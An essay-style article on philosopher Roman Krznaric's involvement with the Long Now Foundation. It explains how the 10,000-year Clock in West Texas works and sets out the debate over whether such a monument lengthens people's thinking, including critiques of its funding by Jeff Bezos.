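# Roman Krznaric, the Long Now Foundation and the 10,000-year clock

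## The Long Now Foundation and its clock

Roman Krznaric is a social philosopher and the author of *The Good Ancestor* (2020), about what people alive now owe to future generations. He has worked within the community around the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and applies its ideas about time to his own work on ecology and politics.

The Long Now Foundation, established in 1996, promotes thinking on a scale of 10,000 years. Its founders include Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a do-it-yourself guide of the American counterculture; Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who built one of the fastest computers of its day; and Brian Eno, an English musician. Its best-known project is the Clock of the Long Now, a mechanical clock hundreds of feet tall inside a mountain in West Texas. Hillis designed it to keep time for 10,000 years.

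### Eno's long now

The phrase "the long now" goes back to 1978, when Eno was new to New York and a rich acquaintance invited him to a housewarming. Eno recalls in *The Big Here and Long Now* that the taxi took him through increasingly dingy streets to a building with two drunks on the steps, where the lift opened on a multi-million-dollar loft. When he asked the hostess whether the neighbourhood was interesting, she laughed and said the neighbourhood was outside. Eno called this a "small here" because her sense of "here" ended at her own walls.

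He found the same narrowness in how New Yorkers treated time. In *The Long Now*, the talk that opened the Foundation's lecture series, Eno (2003) said that for the young artists he knew, "now" was short, running from about the start of last week to the end of next. They had come to make their fortunes, planned to move on, and had no stake in the city's future. That December he wrote in his notebook, in a passage the Foundation reproduces, that he wanted to be living in "a Big Here and a Long Now".

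A long now, in Eno's sense, is a present that people feel includes the past it grew from and the future it will shape. It has no set length and can stretch to centuries or millennia. The Foundation chose 10,000 years at the suggestion of Peter Schwartz, a corporate futurist on its founding board. According to the Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock*, he picked that figure because humans have had a stable climate and advancing technology for about that long. Counting 10,000 years in both directions gives a span of 20,000 years with the present in the middle. A diagram on the Foundation's home page labels three days "now", thirty years "nowadays" and the full 20,000 years "the long now". Nothing guarantees another 10,000 years, and the Foundation elsewhere calls the midpoint an implicit statement of optimism.

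Eno was alarmed that societies living in the short now had more power than foresight. Companies plan for the next shareholders' meeting and politicians for the next opinion poll, yet these same societies have the technical means to cause changes that will last for centuries. Eno says on the Foundation's home page that "civilizations with longer nows look after things better."

Eno's reasons for believing it vary in strength. The simplest is that people look after what they consider theirs. Someone whose "here" includes the street will care about the street, and someone whose "now" includes the next few centuries will care whether there is enough fresh water in them. He also appeals to moral history. Slaveholding societies once left slaves outside their circle of empathy, until slavery "just stopped feeling right", and Eno thinks that great-grandchildren and their great-grandchildren could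 enter the circle in a similar way. He also draws on Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which found that rivals who meet repeatedly tend to start cooperating. British and German troops who faced each other week after week in the First World War stopped shelling one another, and their commanders broke up the truces by rotating the units.

Axelrod's case applies only partly to the long now. The soldiers could return a favour or punish a betrayal, but people living in the year 7000 cannot do either to anyone alive today. Repeated dealings may explain why a longer now would improve conduct among neighbours and colleagues, but care for remote descendants has to rest on wider empathy. Eno thought people had grown more sympathetic towards distant cultures but less connected to their own descendants.

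### Hillis's proposal and Brand's book

When Hillis was a child, people talked about what would happen by the year 2000. In the 1990s they were still talking about the year 2000, as if the future had been "shrinking one year, per year, for my entire life", as he wrote in *The Millennium Clock* (*Wired*, 1995). He had been thinking about a very slow clock since the late 1980s. According to Times Higher Education, he first proposed it publicly in 1993, as a large mechanical clock ("think Stonehenge") that would get people thinking past the barrier of the millennium. By the time the *Wired* essay appeared, Eno had named the Clock.

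At first Hillis meant to build the clock as a personal project. His engineering friends worried about the power source, while Brand started thinking about the organisation that would take care of it. In 1996 Brand led a group of these friends in incorporating a nonprofit, and Eno also named it at a design meeting the next year. The first prototype ran on New Year's Eve 1999, when it struck twice, very slowly. It is now in the Science Museum in London.

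Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now* came out in 1999, and the Foundation treats it as a kind of founding manifesto. Its central claim is about responsibility. Brand defines "now" as the period in which people feel they live, act and are responsible, which for most of them lasts about a week, sometimes a year. The Apollo photographs of the Earth had given people a sense of "the big here", and he wanted something that would do the same for time. The Clock was one candidate, and others included scientific studies that run for generations, very large and slow projects, durable institutions, and rewards for slow, responsible behaviour. He also proposed a 10,000-year library to go with the Clock. The task, as he put it, was to "make the world safe for hurry, by slowing some parts way down", which did not require everyone to slow down.

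In the same book, Brand uses the idea of "pace layers" to explain which parts of a civilisation should be slow. He divides a civilisation into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Experiments happen in the fast layers, while the slow layers preserve what has worked and keep the civilisation stable when an experiment fails. Problems start when a fast layer forces a slow one to change at its speed, as when a timber trade fells a forest faster than it can grow back. The Long Now Foundation's *Pace Layers 02026–02027 Annual Journal* is named after the idea.

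That title has an extra zero because the Foundation writes years with five digits, so 2026 becomes 02026. Wikipedia's *Long Now Foundation* says the practice addresses the "Year 10,000 problem", in which software that allows only four digits for the year will fail in the year 10,000, much as software with two-digit years threatened to fail in 2000. The extra zero also helps human readers by making a date such as 02026 look early in a long count. Hillis had complained that the three zeros of 2000 acted as a wall that people could not see over.

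### How the Clock works

In his 1995 essay Hillis imagined a clock that ticks once a year, with a hand that advances once a century and a cuckoo that comes out once a millennium. People still picture it that way, but the clock in Texas ticks every ten seconds, according to Physics Today's *Time for the future* (2012), and has a three-metre titanium pendulum that weighs 110 kilograms. Eno thought one cuckoo every thousand years gave visitors a little too little, and turned to bells. A set of anniversary chambers keeps part of Hillis's original idea. The builders plan to make a mechanical display for the tenth year themselves. For the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th years they will provide only the power and the trigger and leave the displays to future generations, according to the project's website, 10,000 Year Clock.

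The Clock hangs in a vertical shaft 500 feet tall and 12 feet wide, with a spiral staircase cut into the rock around it. At the summit, sunlight enters through a cupola with a sapphire window and heats a chamber of air. This moves a graphite cylinder, which winds the Clock a little. The chamber cools at night, and the cycle can begin again. The Long Now Foundation says this is enough to keep the pendulum going for 500 years without human help. A heavy hanging weight stores surplus energy, so the Clock could also keep running for several decades if a volcano or an asteroid darkened the sky.

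Every pendulum drifts, so the Clock corrects itself by the sun. The heated chamber also gives a mechanical signal at solar noon, when the sun is highest. Over a year, solar noon shifts up to about fifteen minutes either side of noon on a steady clock, because the Earth's orbit is an ellipse and its axis is tilted. The Equation of Time Cam, a specially shaped part, carries a precomputed correction for this and for much slower changes in the Earth's orbit and spin across the full 10,000 years. Those slow changes are hard to determine precisely. *Time in the 10,000-Year Clock*, a 2011 paper on the design, cites research on historical eclipses and melting polar ice, both of which bear on how fast the Earth turns. The Foundation says only that the correction happens at solar noon, while Hillis describes a sunbeam that reaches down the shaft around the summer solstice.

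Sunlight powers the clock's timekeeping, but moving the big dials takes far more energy than the daily warming provides, so visitors have to supply it. The display stays at the moment the last visitor left. When new visitors turn a hand wheel, the sun, moon and stars advance to the present, where the mechanism halts. In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock*, Hillis hopes that this will give people a feeling of continuity with whoever came before. Ringing the bells takes even more effort. Two or three people push a capstan, a winch of the sort that raised the anchors of sailing ships, to lift a 10,000-pound weight, and the bells then ring at noon. If nobody comes for a very long time, stored surplus energy can eventually ring them.

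Eno found the scheme for the chimes while playing with a calculator. Ten bells, each rung once, can sound in 10! (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1) different orders, or 3,628,800. He noticed that this was almost the number of days in 10,000 years, and asked Hillis for a procedure that would run through every order without repeating one. The Clock does this mechanically with a train of slotted Geneva wheels, which turn continuous rotation into separate steps. Ten thousand calendar years contain 3,652,425 days, so at one order a day the orders would run out after about 9,935 years. The Foundation says that the chimes will not repeat for over 10,000 years. That is true if the mechanism uses up an order only when the bells ring, since many days will pass without visitors.

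Most of the remaining design deals with wear and with people. The bearings are ceramic because metal parts that barely move for centuries can fuse together, and they need no oil, which would evaporate and gather grit. People should be able to maintain the Clock with Bronze Age tools and work out its principles by looking at it, without a manual. Hillis considered people a greater danger than corrosion. He wrote in 1995 that they scrap old things that do not matter to them and sooner or later destroy the ones that become symbols. The site is therefore remote, and visitors will reach it only by a hard climb through desert.

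### Site, money and progress

The mountain is in the Sierra Diablo range, on land owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. The Foundation first chose Nevada, where it bought a mountain property in 1999. It moved the Clock to Texas after Bezos announced a $42 million donation in 2011, as Ialenti recounts in *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*. Hillis describes a gradual change, in which a practice clock planned for Texas had to meet such demanding standards underground that it became the real one.

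The $42 million figure, which Tweney reports in *How to Make a Clock Run for 10,000 Years*, comes from Bezos himself and dates from before most of the work. Hillis wrote in February 2024 that the Clock had cost much more than he first guessed, that the underground space had cost more than the Clock itself, and that nobody yet knew the final cost. The Foundation has spent none of its own money on construction and will not own or maintain the Texas clock. Bezos gave his reason in a message that GeekWire published, writing that people can now create problems on the scale of a civilisation and are likely to need more long-term thinking.

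Contractors finished boring the shaft in 2011, and a robot built for the job then spent years sawing the staircase out of the rock. Installation underground began in 2018. Alexander Rose, who led the project, expected about another year of installation and a year of testing, but the work took longer. In May 2019, when Axel and Hillis spoke for an interview in the journal *e-flux*, some sixty tons of machinery, about half the total, were in the mountain. The bells first rang in 2022. In 2024 Hillis expected the Clock to be fully operational "in the next few years", and in September 2026 the Foundation still described it as being assembled, with no opening date.

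### Why an object

Brand's book had already made the case for long-term thinking. Hillis also wanted a real monument because he thought it would focus the discussion and give people a story to pass on, and he believes that stories outlast everything else. Teller, the stage magician, therefore advised him to make a convincing documentary about building and hiding a clock, without actually building one. Hillis conceded at the time that Teller was in a way right. He later answered that many people who hear about the Clock assume it is only a story, and that the story means more to them when they learn that the machine exists.

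Eno's reason has more to do with the builders. Anyone who designs a real object to last 10,000 years has to ask who will repair it, with what tools, and what they will understand of its makers. After spending part of a day on such questions, Eno found that the rest of the day felt different. He and Brand hoped that the Clock would become an icon for everyone else, as the photographs of the whole Earth had. Hillis also had a narrower audience in mind. In a remark quoted by Longreads, he said the Clock would be worth building if it got ten per cent of Silicon Valley's engineers to spend ten per cent of their time on problems more than ten years from being solved.

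All of these reasons concern people alive now. Hillis told the San Jose Mercury News (2002) that he was building the Clock for the present generation and that whether it really lasted 10,000 years was beside the point. If so, its value depends on whether it changes how anyone thinks. Critics who call it a rich man's distraction doubt that it will. Jonas Salk, who developed the first polio vaccine, raised a similar issue when he sat with Hillis at a dinner shortly before his death in 1995, asking him what question he was really trying to ask. The Foundation now answers with Salk's own question, "Are we being good ancestors?", which also inspired the title of Krznaric's book.

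## Krznaric's part in the Long Now community

### How Salk's question reached him

Krznaric came across Salk's question through the Long Now Foundation. In an interview with Darmody, *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, he traced it to a 1977 speech by Salk and said he then found quite a few people using the phrase "good ancestor" in different ways. In The Investor's Podcast's *Being a Good Ancestor and Thinking Long-Term* (2020), he said only that he first discovered the phrase in Salk's writings. The two accounts are consistent if the Foundation led him to Salk.

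Krznaric says Salk asked the question because nuclear weapons, environmental damage and new technologies had given human actions larger consequences for the future than ever before. In *A New Reality*, written with his son Jonathan, Salk argued that almost everything in nature and society grows along an S-shaped curve, speeding up at first and then slowing until it levels off. He called the lower part of the curve Epoch A and the upper part Epoch B. Krznaric recommended the book in an interview with Henderson, *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*. He summarized its lesson as the need for a population approaching ten billion to replace the individualism and short-term growth of Epoch A with more collective values and longer planning.

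The phrase took decades to catch on, which Krznaric blames on the free-market individualism of the years after 1977. He told Darmody that three later developments had helped it spread. Climate scientists now publish projections that run for centuries, and new technologies such as AI carry long-term risks. People have also come to see how much present-day racism stems from slavery and colonial rule, and the anti-racist writer Layla Saad uses "good ancestor" in that sense.

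Krznaric took the idea of the long now from the founders' writings. He first came across it in Brand's *The Clock of the Long Now*, then went back to Eno's essay, which he found "absolutely electrifying" and kept on his desk for the three years he spent on *The Good Ancestor*. He told Henderson that Brand's book was the first he knew of to examine what long-term thinking is. Brand asked people to care about the future, whereas earlier futurists had tried to predict it.

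Eno's essay was also relevant to a problem Krznaric already had. He had written about empathy for over a decade and had founded the Empathy Museum, an arts organisation, but he had never worked out how to empathise with future generations, whom nobody can talk to. He had also spent ten years as a political scientist, researching and teaching democratic government, without once thinking of them as people without a vote.

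### Re-chalking the White Horse

In the summer of 2019 Krznaric went with Long Now London, a local group linked to the Foundation, to help maintain the White Horse of Uffington. The horse is a figure roughly the size of a football field, cut into a chalk hillside in Oxfordshire about 3,000 years ago, and nobody knows who made it or why. Krznaric described the trip in 2020 on the FUTURES Podcast episode *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*.

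It survives only because people keep tending it. Christopher Daniel, who convenes Long Now London, explains in *Drawn together* (2026) that the outline blurs after a year of neglect, starts to disappear after ten and would be gone after about thirty. Volunteers sit on the slope with hammers and lumps of fresh chalk. They let the weight of the falling hammer crush the chalk into finer and finer pieces, then move on to the next patch. The National Trust, which looks after the site, has a small team there all year and invites a larger group twice a year. Villagers once made a festival of the work, with wrestling, cheese and ale.

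The group values the chalking partly for the feeling of continuity. Daniel told the Long Now Foundation that he was doing the same job as people in 1819, in 819 and around 800 BC. The reasons have changed or been forgotten, but he decided this hardly mattered as long as somebody did the work. He hoped the visit would become a yearly "secular pilgrimage", and by 2023 the group was on its fifth. A member who wrote about that year's trip for the Long Now Foundation thought maintaining friendships was as important a purpose as maintaining the horse.

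The chalking also shows a different way of making something last from the one Hillis chose. He designed the Clock to keep time for 10,000 years, and it can run for centuries without human help. The horse can't last that long without upkeep, and some archaeologists suspect that its makers chose a fragile form on purpose, so that a group of people would have to keep coming back. Its legs, tail and ears have grown and shrunk over the centuries, and decades of over-chalking have left a bulge on its belly. Daniel concludes that people pass on a practice rather than a fixed design. He also mentions other hill figures that vanished when people stopped looking after them.

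Krznaric called the experience "incredibly beautiful" and considered it a kind of cathedral thinking. He also told the FUTURES Podcast that maintenance is not good in itself, since people also work hard to maintain political regimes and the fossil fuel industry. The Foundation's report of the 2019 trip quotes Daniel but does not name Krznaric, so the evidence that Krznaric was there is his own account. His account and the report agree on the season and the task.

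### The 2020 essay

Krznaric set out the framework of *The Good Ancestor* in a 2020 essay for the Long Now Foundation, *Six Ways to Think Long Term*. While researching the book, he spoke to dozens of psychologists, futurists, economists, public officials and investors. They all wanted more long-term thinking, but few could clearly explain what it was, how far ahead it meant looking or how to make it normal. He called this a "conceptual emergency".

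Businesses rarely use "long term" to mean more than a decade, but Krznaric proposes a minimum of a hundred years. That is about the length of a long human life, so anyone who thinks that far ahead has to imagine a world they can influence but will not live to see. He encourages people to think further ahead if they can, and offers the Clock as inspiration. He asks less of some audiences. He told the FUTURES Podcast that when he briefed British MPs in 2020, he suggested they think at least thirty to fifty years ahead.

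The rest of the essay sets six drivers of short-termism against six ways of thinking long. The first driver is digital distraction, the constant clicking and scrolling. The second is the mechanical clock, which has cut time into smaller and smaller pieces since the Middle Ages and had gained a second hand by 1800. The Long Now Foundation, which published the essay, is building a clock itself, though a deliberately slow one. Speculative finance brings booms and busts, and elections keep politicians from looking past the next poll. Risks now spread so quickly through a connected world that even the near future is hard to predict. Krznaric sees the sixth driver, the pursuit of endless economic growth, behind all the others. It pushes the Earth past its ecological limits.

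Against them he sets six ways of thinking:

| Way of thinking | What it involves | An example he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-time humility | Seeing all of human history as a brief moment in the Earth's | If the Earth's history were the length of an arm, a nail file could remove humanity's part |
| Legacy mindset | Wanting strangers in the future to remember us well | Wangari Maathai's Green Belt Movement, which planted 40 million trees in Kenya |
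| Intergenerational justice | Asking what the living owe to later generations | Oglala Lakota decisions that consider the next seven generations |
| Cathedral thinking | Planning projects that take longer than a lifetime | The campaign for women's votes in Britain, which took over fifty years |
| Holistic forecasting | Mapping several paths that civilisation might take | Breakdown, piecemeal reform or transformation |
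| Transcendent goal | Choosing one aim to guide the rest | One-planet thriving |

The list is most useful for separating ideas that people usually group together as "long-term thinking". A sense of deep time is a feeling, justice is a duty, and cathedral thinking is a way of planning that can serve any purpose, so Krznaric can explain why some long-term projects are terrible. Hitler planned a Thousand Year Reich, and North Korea's rulers have handed power down through one family. Both planned far ahead without caring about future people in general. Krznaric therefore says that cathedral thinking needs guidance from intergenerational justice and a transcendent goal, and that none of the six is enough alone.

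He is less convincing on the causes of short-termism. He names six but doesn't measure their relative importance, so his view that growth underlies the others is a matter of judgement. He bases his hope for change on crises. The Second World War led to new long-term institutions such as the World Health Organisation, and he thought the pandemic might do the same.

### Talks and events, 2020 to 2024

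The book came out in Britain in July 2020. That month Salon London, independently of the Foundation, organised a free online event called *How to Be A Good Ancestor*, announced for 23 July. It was to open with a short talk by Krznaric. Eno and Krznaric's partner Kate Raworth, an economist and the author of *Doughnut Economics*, would then join him for a conversation about long-term thinking. The advertised subjects included indigenous traditions, neuroscience, the history of London's sewers and political "guardians of the future".

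Krznaric gave a talk for the Foundation, *Becoming a Better Ancestor*, on 28 October 2020. He started from the idea that people can switch instantly from thinking about seconds to thinking about years or centuries. He argued that the need to use this ability had never been more urgent, whether for public health, technological risks or the ecological crisis. He described the same tug of war as in the essay, and said that losing it would mean the breakdown of civilisation. The Foundation released the talk as an 83-minute podcast that November.

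Krznaric had discussed the psychology in more detail in an interview that The Investor's Podcast released two days before the talk. There he contrasted a "marshmallow brain", which wants rewards now, with an "acorn brain", which plans ahead. The marshmallow comes from a 1960s experiment in which children could have a second marshmallow if they left the first alone for fifteen minutes. About two thirds of them ate the first one. The acorn refers to planting for posterity. Krznaric places the acorn brain in the frontal lobe, which is more developed in humans than in most animals. A chimpanzee will strip a branch to fish for termites but will not make a dozen such tools and save them for next week.

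In the same interview he led the host through an exercise in which the listener pictures a child they love, then the same person thirty years later, and then that person's ninetieth birthday party, with the world of that time outside the window. In the version Krznaric described to Darmody, someone at the party placed a great-grandchild in his daughter's arms, and he asked what the baby would need. The answer included other people, clean air and food, and therefore a living world, which everyone else's descendants would need too. The exercise offers one way to build the empathy for remote descendants that Eno's idea depends on, because it starts with a child the listener already loves and extends that concern to strangers.

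Krznaric's best evidence that such exercises work comes from Future Design, a Japanese method of town planning. Organisers ask one group of residents to plan as themselves and another to put on ceremonial robes and plan as people living in 2060. Krznaric told Darmody that the second group usually proposed more radical plans, and that in several towns it was willing to pay higher water rates for better pipes when the first group was not. This shows that a role can change what people choose while they are playing it, but not whether the change lasts afterwards.

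That December he also spoke with Grant Stephen, the president of Long Now Boston, in a conversation called *Why Be a Good Ancestor?* (2020). He argued that complex global problems call for a long view, and that people should rethink their priorities in their own lives, in business and in civic institutions.

Four years later, on 22 November 2024, he returned to the Foundation with Raworth to give the talk *What Doughnut Economics Can Learn From History*. His book *History for Tomorrow* had come out that July. Raworth's "doughnut" is a picture of an economy with two limits. The inner ring marks the minimum everyone needs for a decent life, and the outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can take. A good economy stays between the two. Krznaric and Raworth used this picture to study past societies for clues about how to build economies that restore the living world.

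The talk gave Raworth's economics a place in the Foundation's programme. The Long Now Foundation (2025) named their work alongside Eno's essay when it described how it tries to widen people's thinking. It credited Eno with setting the tone and presented doughnut economics as one of the more recent ideas it had showcased.

### Fellow and member

Krznaric was a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation in 2020. The Foundation used that title alongside his essay and on the page for his October talk, and he used it in interviews. An older Foundation profile also lists the title and describes him as "proud to be Long Now member number 8615".

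The Long Now Foundation's current profile, *Roman Krznaric*, still gives his member number but no longer lists the fellowship. It describes him as a Senior Research Fellow at Oxford University's Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing and a member of the Club of Rome, an international group known for its work on the limits of economic growth. DLD's *Roman Krznaric*, the speaker page of a conference where he spoke in Munich in 2026, still lists him as a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, but conference biographies are often out of date, so this is weak evidence that he still holds the post. Either way, he is a member and repeat speaker who did not help found the organisation or design the Clock.

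### What he took over

Krznaric uses the founders' language throughout his work. He ends the 2020 essay by calling for "a longer now", and he used the same phrase with Darmody when describing how new technologies make people think further ahead. Years in the essay also have the Foundation's extra zero, as in 01700 and 02008, although that may be house style rather than his choice.

Krznaric asks people to think a hundred years ahead and treats the Foundation's standard of 10,000 years as an aspiration. A century is short enough for people to imagine a particular person living at the end of it, which his birthday exercise depends on.

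He also shares the community's habit of looking for old precedents, though he did not get it only from there. In an earlier book, *The Wonderbox*, he had already searched history for advice on how to live. In the essay he compares London's Victorian sewers with medieval cathedrals, and suggests that "sewer thinking" might be a better name than "cathedral thinking". He also told Henderson that H. G. Wells had anticipated Eno's idea of the long now in a 1902 essay, "The Discovery of the Future".

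## Whether the clock can lengthen people's thinking

### A secular altarpiece

In his 2020 interview with the FUTURES Podcast, Krznaric called the Clock "a secular altarpiece to a long-term thinking civilisation". He counted its builders among the artists in a list of what he calls time rebels, people and movements that work against short-termism. Others come from the ecological movement, including Greta Thunberg and his eleven-year-old twins, who had joined climate protests. Some work through the law, such as Our Children's Trust, which campaigns in the United States for a right to a clean and healthy atmosphere.

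Krznaric groups the Clock with Future Library, a work that the artist Katie Paterson began in 2014. Each year for a hundred years, a well-known writer contributes a text that nobody will read until 2114. The project will then print all hundred on paper from a thousand trees now growing outside Oslo. Margaret Atwood contributed the first text. Krznaric describes the project as a gift to the future and compares it with the Māori idea of whakapapa, a line of descent that joins the living to those before and after them. The project also lasts a century, which is his minimum for long-term thinking.

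Krznaric did not explain the word "altarpiece". An altarpiece gives a congregation something to look at while it thinks about what it already believes. If he meant this, the Clock would mainly help people who already care about the future. The word also suits Krznaric as a secular writer who thinks reverence can move people to act. He once asked the atheist Richard Dawkins whether the ecological crisis justified encouraging a spiritual connection with the living world. Dawkins preferred the scientific arguments but, as Krznaric paraphrases him, could see practical reasons for encouraging such a connection.

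*The Good Ancestor* discusses the Clock in its chapter on deep-time humility. According to a review in the RIBA Journal, the chapter describes two opposing trends that began in the eighteenth century. Geologists were extending people's sense of time while clocks were dividing the day ever more finely, and by the year 2000 much financial trading depended on microseconds. Krznaric celebrates objects that encourage a longer view, including the Clock and Memory of Mankind, a project by the artist Martin Kunze with a time frame of a million years. He also recommends bristlecone pines almost 5,000 years old and olive trees that have borne fruit for more than 3,000 years.

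### Deep-time art and the factory clock

Krznaric doubts how much such works have achieved. He told the FUTURES Podcast that artists have made deep-time art for two hundred years, since geologists showed that the Earth was very old. In the 1830s watercolourists used newly found ichthyosaur skeletons to picture the ancient life of Lyme Bay, on the English coast. Photographers now plan exposures lasting thousands of years. He said none of it had overcome "the short-termism of the iPhone and the factory clock". He made the same complaint to Darmody, adding that the idea of an ancient Earth emerged just as the Industrial Revolution was speeding life up. He did not say whether his criticism applied to the Clock.

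Krznaric wants artists to make work that shifts politics and economics. His model is a print of the slave ship *Brookes*, which he dates to 1787. The print showed how traders could fit slaves into the ship. It spread widely and helped the campaign against the slave trade. He also cites Lewis Hine, who slipped into American factories in the early twentieth century and photographed the children working there. Public outrage at the pictures led to new laws against child labour.

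Both the print and the photographs showed a particular wrong to viewers who could press their governments to stop it. The Clock's builders deliberately accuse nobody and propose no law. Alexander Rose, the Foundation's executive director at the time, said in Marketplace's *A clock for the next civilization* (2023) that they try to be "very nonprescriptive" about what people should think when they encounter it. By the standard of the *Brookes* print, the Clock is weak political art. But Krznaric does not judge everything by that standard. He says he does not want to be too instrumental about the arts, and he admires an early work in which Paterson let callers phone a melting glacier and listen to it.

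He repeated the challenge in April 2025, in a keynote to an arts festivals summit in Edinburgh. Eye to Eye's *Becoming good ancestors* reports that he argued cultural organisations have a responsibility to widen people's time horizons. He said that emotions often change people when facts alone do not, and cited Eno's book *What Art Does* in support. His examples included Future Library and Longplayer, a piece of music that began on 1 January 2000 and will end on the last day of 2999. The published account does not mention the Clock.

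Krznaric praises the 10,000-year clock, but he lists the mechanical clock among the causes of short-termism. In his history, medieval merchants needed to measure time for trade, and factory owners later needed to time their workers. When he watched a recording of himself discussing long-term thinking on Sky News, he saw a share price flickering above his head. He objects to clocks that divide the day into small equal units and make people keep up with them.

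Krznaric can consistently blame factory clocks and admire the Texas clock, because nobody will use it to schedule work. Rose says it has no hour, minute or second hand. Its astronomical dials include a slow swing of the Earth's axis that takes almost 26,000 years. Forbes (2018) observed in The Conversation that the clock is primarily a symbol, about as useful stopped as ticking. Krznaric would like people to live by something closer to the Balinese calendar, with its cycles within cycles, and a clock that displays the cycles of the sky is more like that calendar than like a wristwatch.

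Krznaric's main concern is the living world, but the cycles on the clock's dials are astronomical. In *Fatally Confused* (2012), the philosopher Michelle Bastian argued that clock time appears to coordinate everything, yet fails to coordinate people with some of the most pressing ecological changes. The Texas clock shares this limitation, since it could keep perfect time through a mass extinction. The Long Now Foundation has also co-commissioned a clock from the artist Jonathon Keats, announced for spring 2025, that comes closer to what Krznaric wants because it measures the growth of bristlecone pines. It is 18 feet tall and has two pendulums.

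### Ten thousand years, a hundred, or thirty

The Foundation's 10,000 years are meant to change people's perspective, and nobody expects to plan that far ahead. Hillis told Scientific American that a long-lasting clock might help people think about the year 3000 "as more than just an abstraction". The Clock's makers hope for practical effects on shorter timescales. Hillis wanted to inspire engineers to think just ten years ahead. Rose hopes that people planning a one-year project will point to the Clock and ask why theirs should not take a hundred years, which looks manageable next to 10,000.

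Krznaric's hundred-year horizon has an ethical purpose, since it takes people past their own deaths. He suggested thirty to fifty years to British MPs, rather than the seven generations he puts at 150 or 200 years, because talk of seven generations does not work with every audience. He calls this packaging. He has found that even wealthy investors who disagree with him about capitalism will talk about their legacy.

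Fifty years also matters because governments usually discount future benefits when they assess public investment, a method Krznaric likens to compound interest in reverse. At 4 per cent a year, a benefit worth £100 counts as about £14 if it arrives in fifty years and £2 in a hundred. Krznaric says that anything more than fifty years away effectively drops out of the calculation, which counts against projects such as tidal power. An MP who took even Krznaric's shortest horizon seriously would have to question this method.

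Forbes argues in The Conversation that 10,000 years is too long, and that thinking on that scale would lead to "paralysis, rather than responsibility". He would welcome a move from weeks and months to decades and centuries, but thinks millennia take people out of the settings in which things matter to them, such as their life plans and their society. On that scale it is hard to see why a railway, a pension scheme or even a country is important. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who warned that seeing oneself as a brief speck in the universe produces something close to indifference.

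Ialenti, an anthropologist who joined a Long Now camping trip in Nevada, takes the opposite view in his *Noema* essay. He thinks the long view corrects "tempocentrism", the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Robert Textor's term for being too centred on one's own time. Yet he wrote in his notebook that the desert could "grind up one's short-term predicaments into the shifting sands of deep time". Seeing one's problems this way can be a relief, but it is also close to the indifference Forbes fears.

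Krznaric draws a different lesson from human smallness, asking what right such a recent species has to wreck in two centuries a living world that took billions of years to evolve. His argument gives deep time a moral purpose, but visitors to the Clock may still feel indifferent rather than responsible. Forbes's objection does little to weaken Krznaric's practical advice, because Krznaric asks people to plan for the decades and centuries that Forbes prefers.

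### The patron's other clock

Other critics object to the Clock because of who is paying for it. In January 2020, the political scientist David Karpf attacked it in *Wired*, which had been one of the project's greatest supporters, in an article titled "The Ten-Thousand-Year Clock Is a Waste of Time". Ialenti quotes Karpf calling the Clock a "Gilded Age distraction" and criticising futurists who reassure the technology elite of their own genius. According to Marketplace, Karpf also linked it to Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, and saw both as escapist fantasies that occupy the wealthy while real problems go unsolved. The Drift's *Eternity Now* notes that both projects are near the town of Van Horn.

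Ialenti replied in 2022 that Bezos's $42 million was small beside the $105 million budget of the film *The Smurfs 2*. He added that privileged people also paid for cathedrals and pyramids, which still fascinate everyone else. The comparison of costs is weak, since $42 million was only an early figure and the film, unlike the clock, was not meant to teach responsibility for the future. The point about cathedrals is better, since a monument can outlive its patron's reputation. Ialenti gives the example of Stonehenge, which a writer in 1599 called a "huge dumb heape" and UNESCO now protects as world heritage.

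In another answer to Ialenti, Long Now members called the Clock a "piece of theater" and said that critics who discuss what one generation leaves to the next are doing what it was designed to make people do. Rose told Marketplace much the same about people who say the Clock may not work. This defence is convenient because any attention then counts as success, even though a critic can think about the Clock for an afternoon without planning any further ahead afterwards.

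Karpf's criticism hardly applies to Krznaric, who does not offer the Clock as a substitute for climate policy. In the interview where he praises the Clock, he spends much longer on courts, city governments and citizens' assemblies (panels of randomly chosen members of the public).

Bastian (2024), in *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, calls the Clock an example of "chronowashing", a version of greenwashing in which a show of concern about time hides harmful practices. Bezos pays for the Clock in Texas, but his company also runs what she calls the Clock of Amazon, which trains customers to expect everything at once and sets a very fast pace for warehouse workers on insecure contracts. Amazon's storage charges also give sellers a reason to discard goods that do not sell quickly, and in 2021 ITV News found one British warehouse destroying millions of unused items. Bastian compares the Foundation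 to museums that take money from the oil company BP, and thinks it loses credibility unless it speaks out about its funder. She also responds to Ialenti about the money, saying that an Amazon delivery driver on 2022 wages would have to work for at least 1,346 years to earn $42 million.

She argues more broadly that it is wrong to blame short-term thinking. Pollution caused about nine million premature deaths in 2019, or one in six of all deaths, so nobody needs to look centuries ahead to see the harm. She thinks powerful people ignore it because it falls on others, disproportionately people of colour and Indigenous peoples. She also uses Eno's own story to criticise the project. He had wanted a Big Here as well as a Long Now, and she says the Big Here has disappeared. She thinks secure incomes and wealth redistribution might support long-term thinking better than a clock in a billionaire's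 mountain.

Ialenti had already conceded part of this when he wrote that the Clock faces forms of short-termism that benefit the technology industry financially, and that few people would consider it the most realistic remedy. His case for patience concerns how later societies may see the Clock, which does little to help a warehouse worker now.

Krznaric has a partial answer to Bastian. He told Darmody that people on the margins, such as anti-racist campaigners and Native American peoples, often think further ahead than those who are better off, even though being a good ancestor might look like a privilege of the comfortable. He also treats racism inherited from slavery as a present harm. Still, he presents short-termism as the central problem, and Bastian cites *The Good Ancestor* among the books that discuss the Clock as a spur to responsibility. Her doubt that the Clock can compete with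 Amazon closely resembles his remark about the iPhone and the factory clock.

### Evidence of an effect

Both sides rely mostly on reasoning and personal experience. Hillis said in *e-flux* that he began the Clock because he wanted an excuse to think longer term, and that his friends turned out to want one too. Paterson told WPR that watching her fifteen-minute cosmic hourglass "slows you down". These accounts show that making or watching such a work can affect someone's mood and attention, but not that it changes what people later vote for, buy or build.

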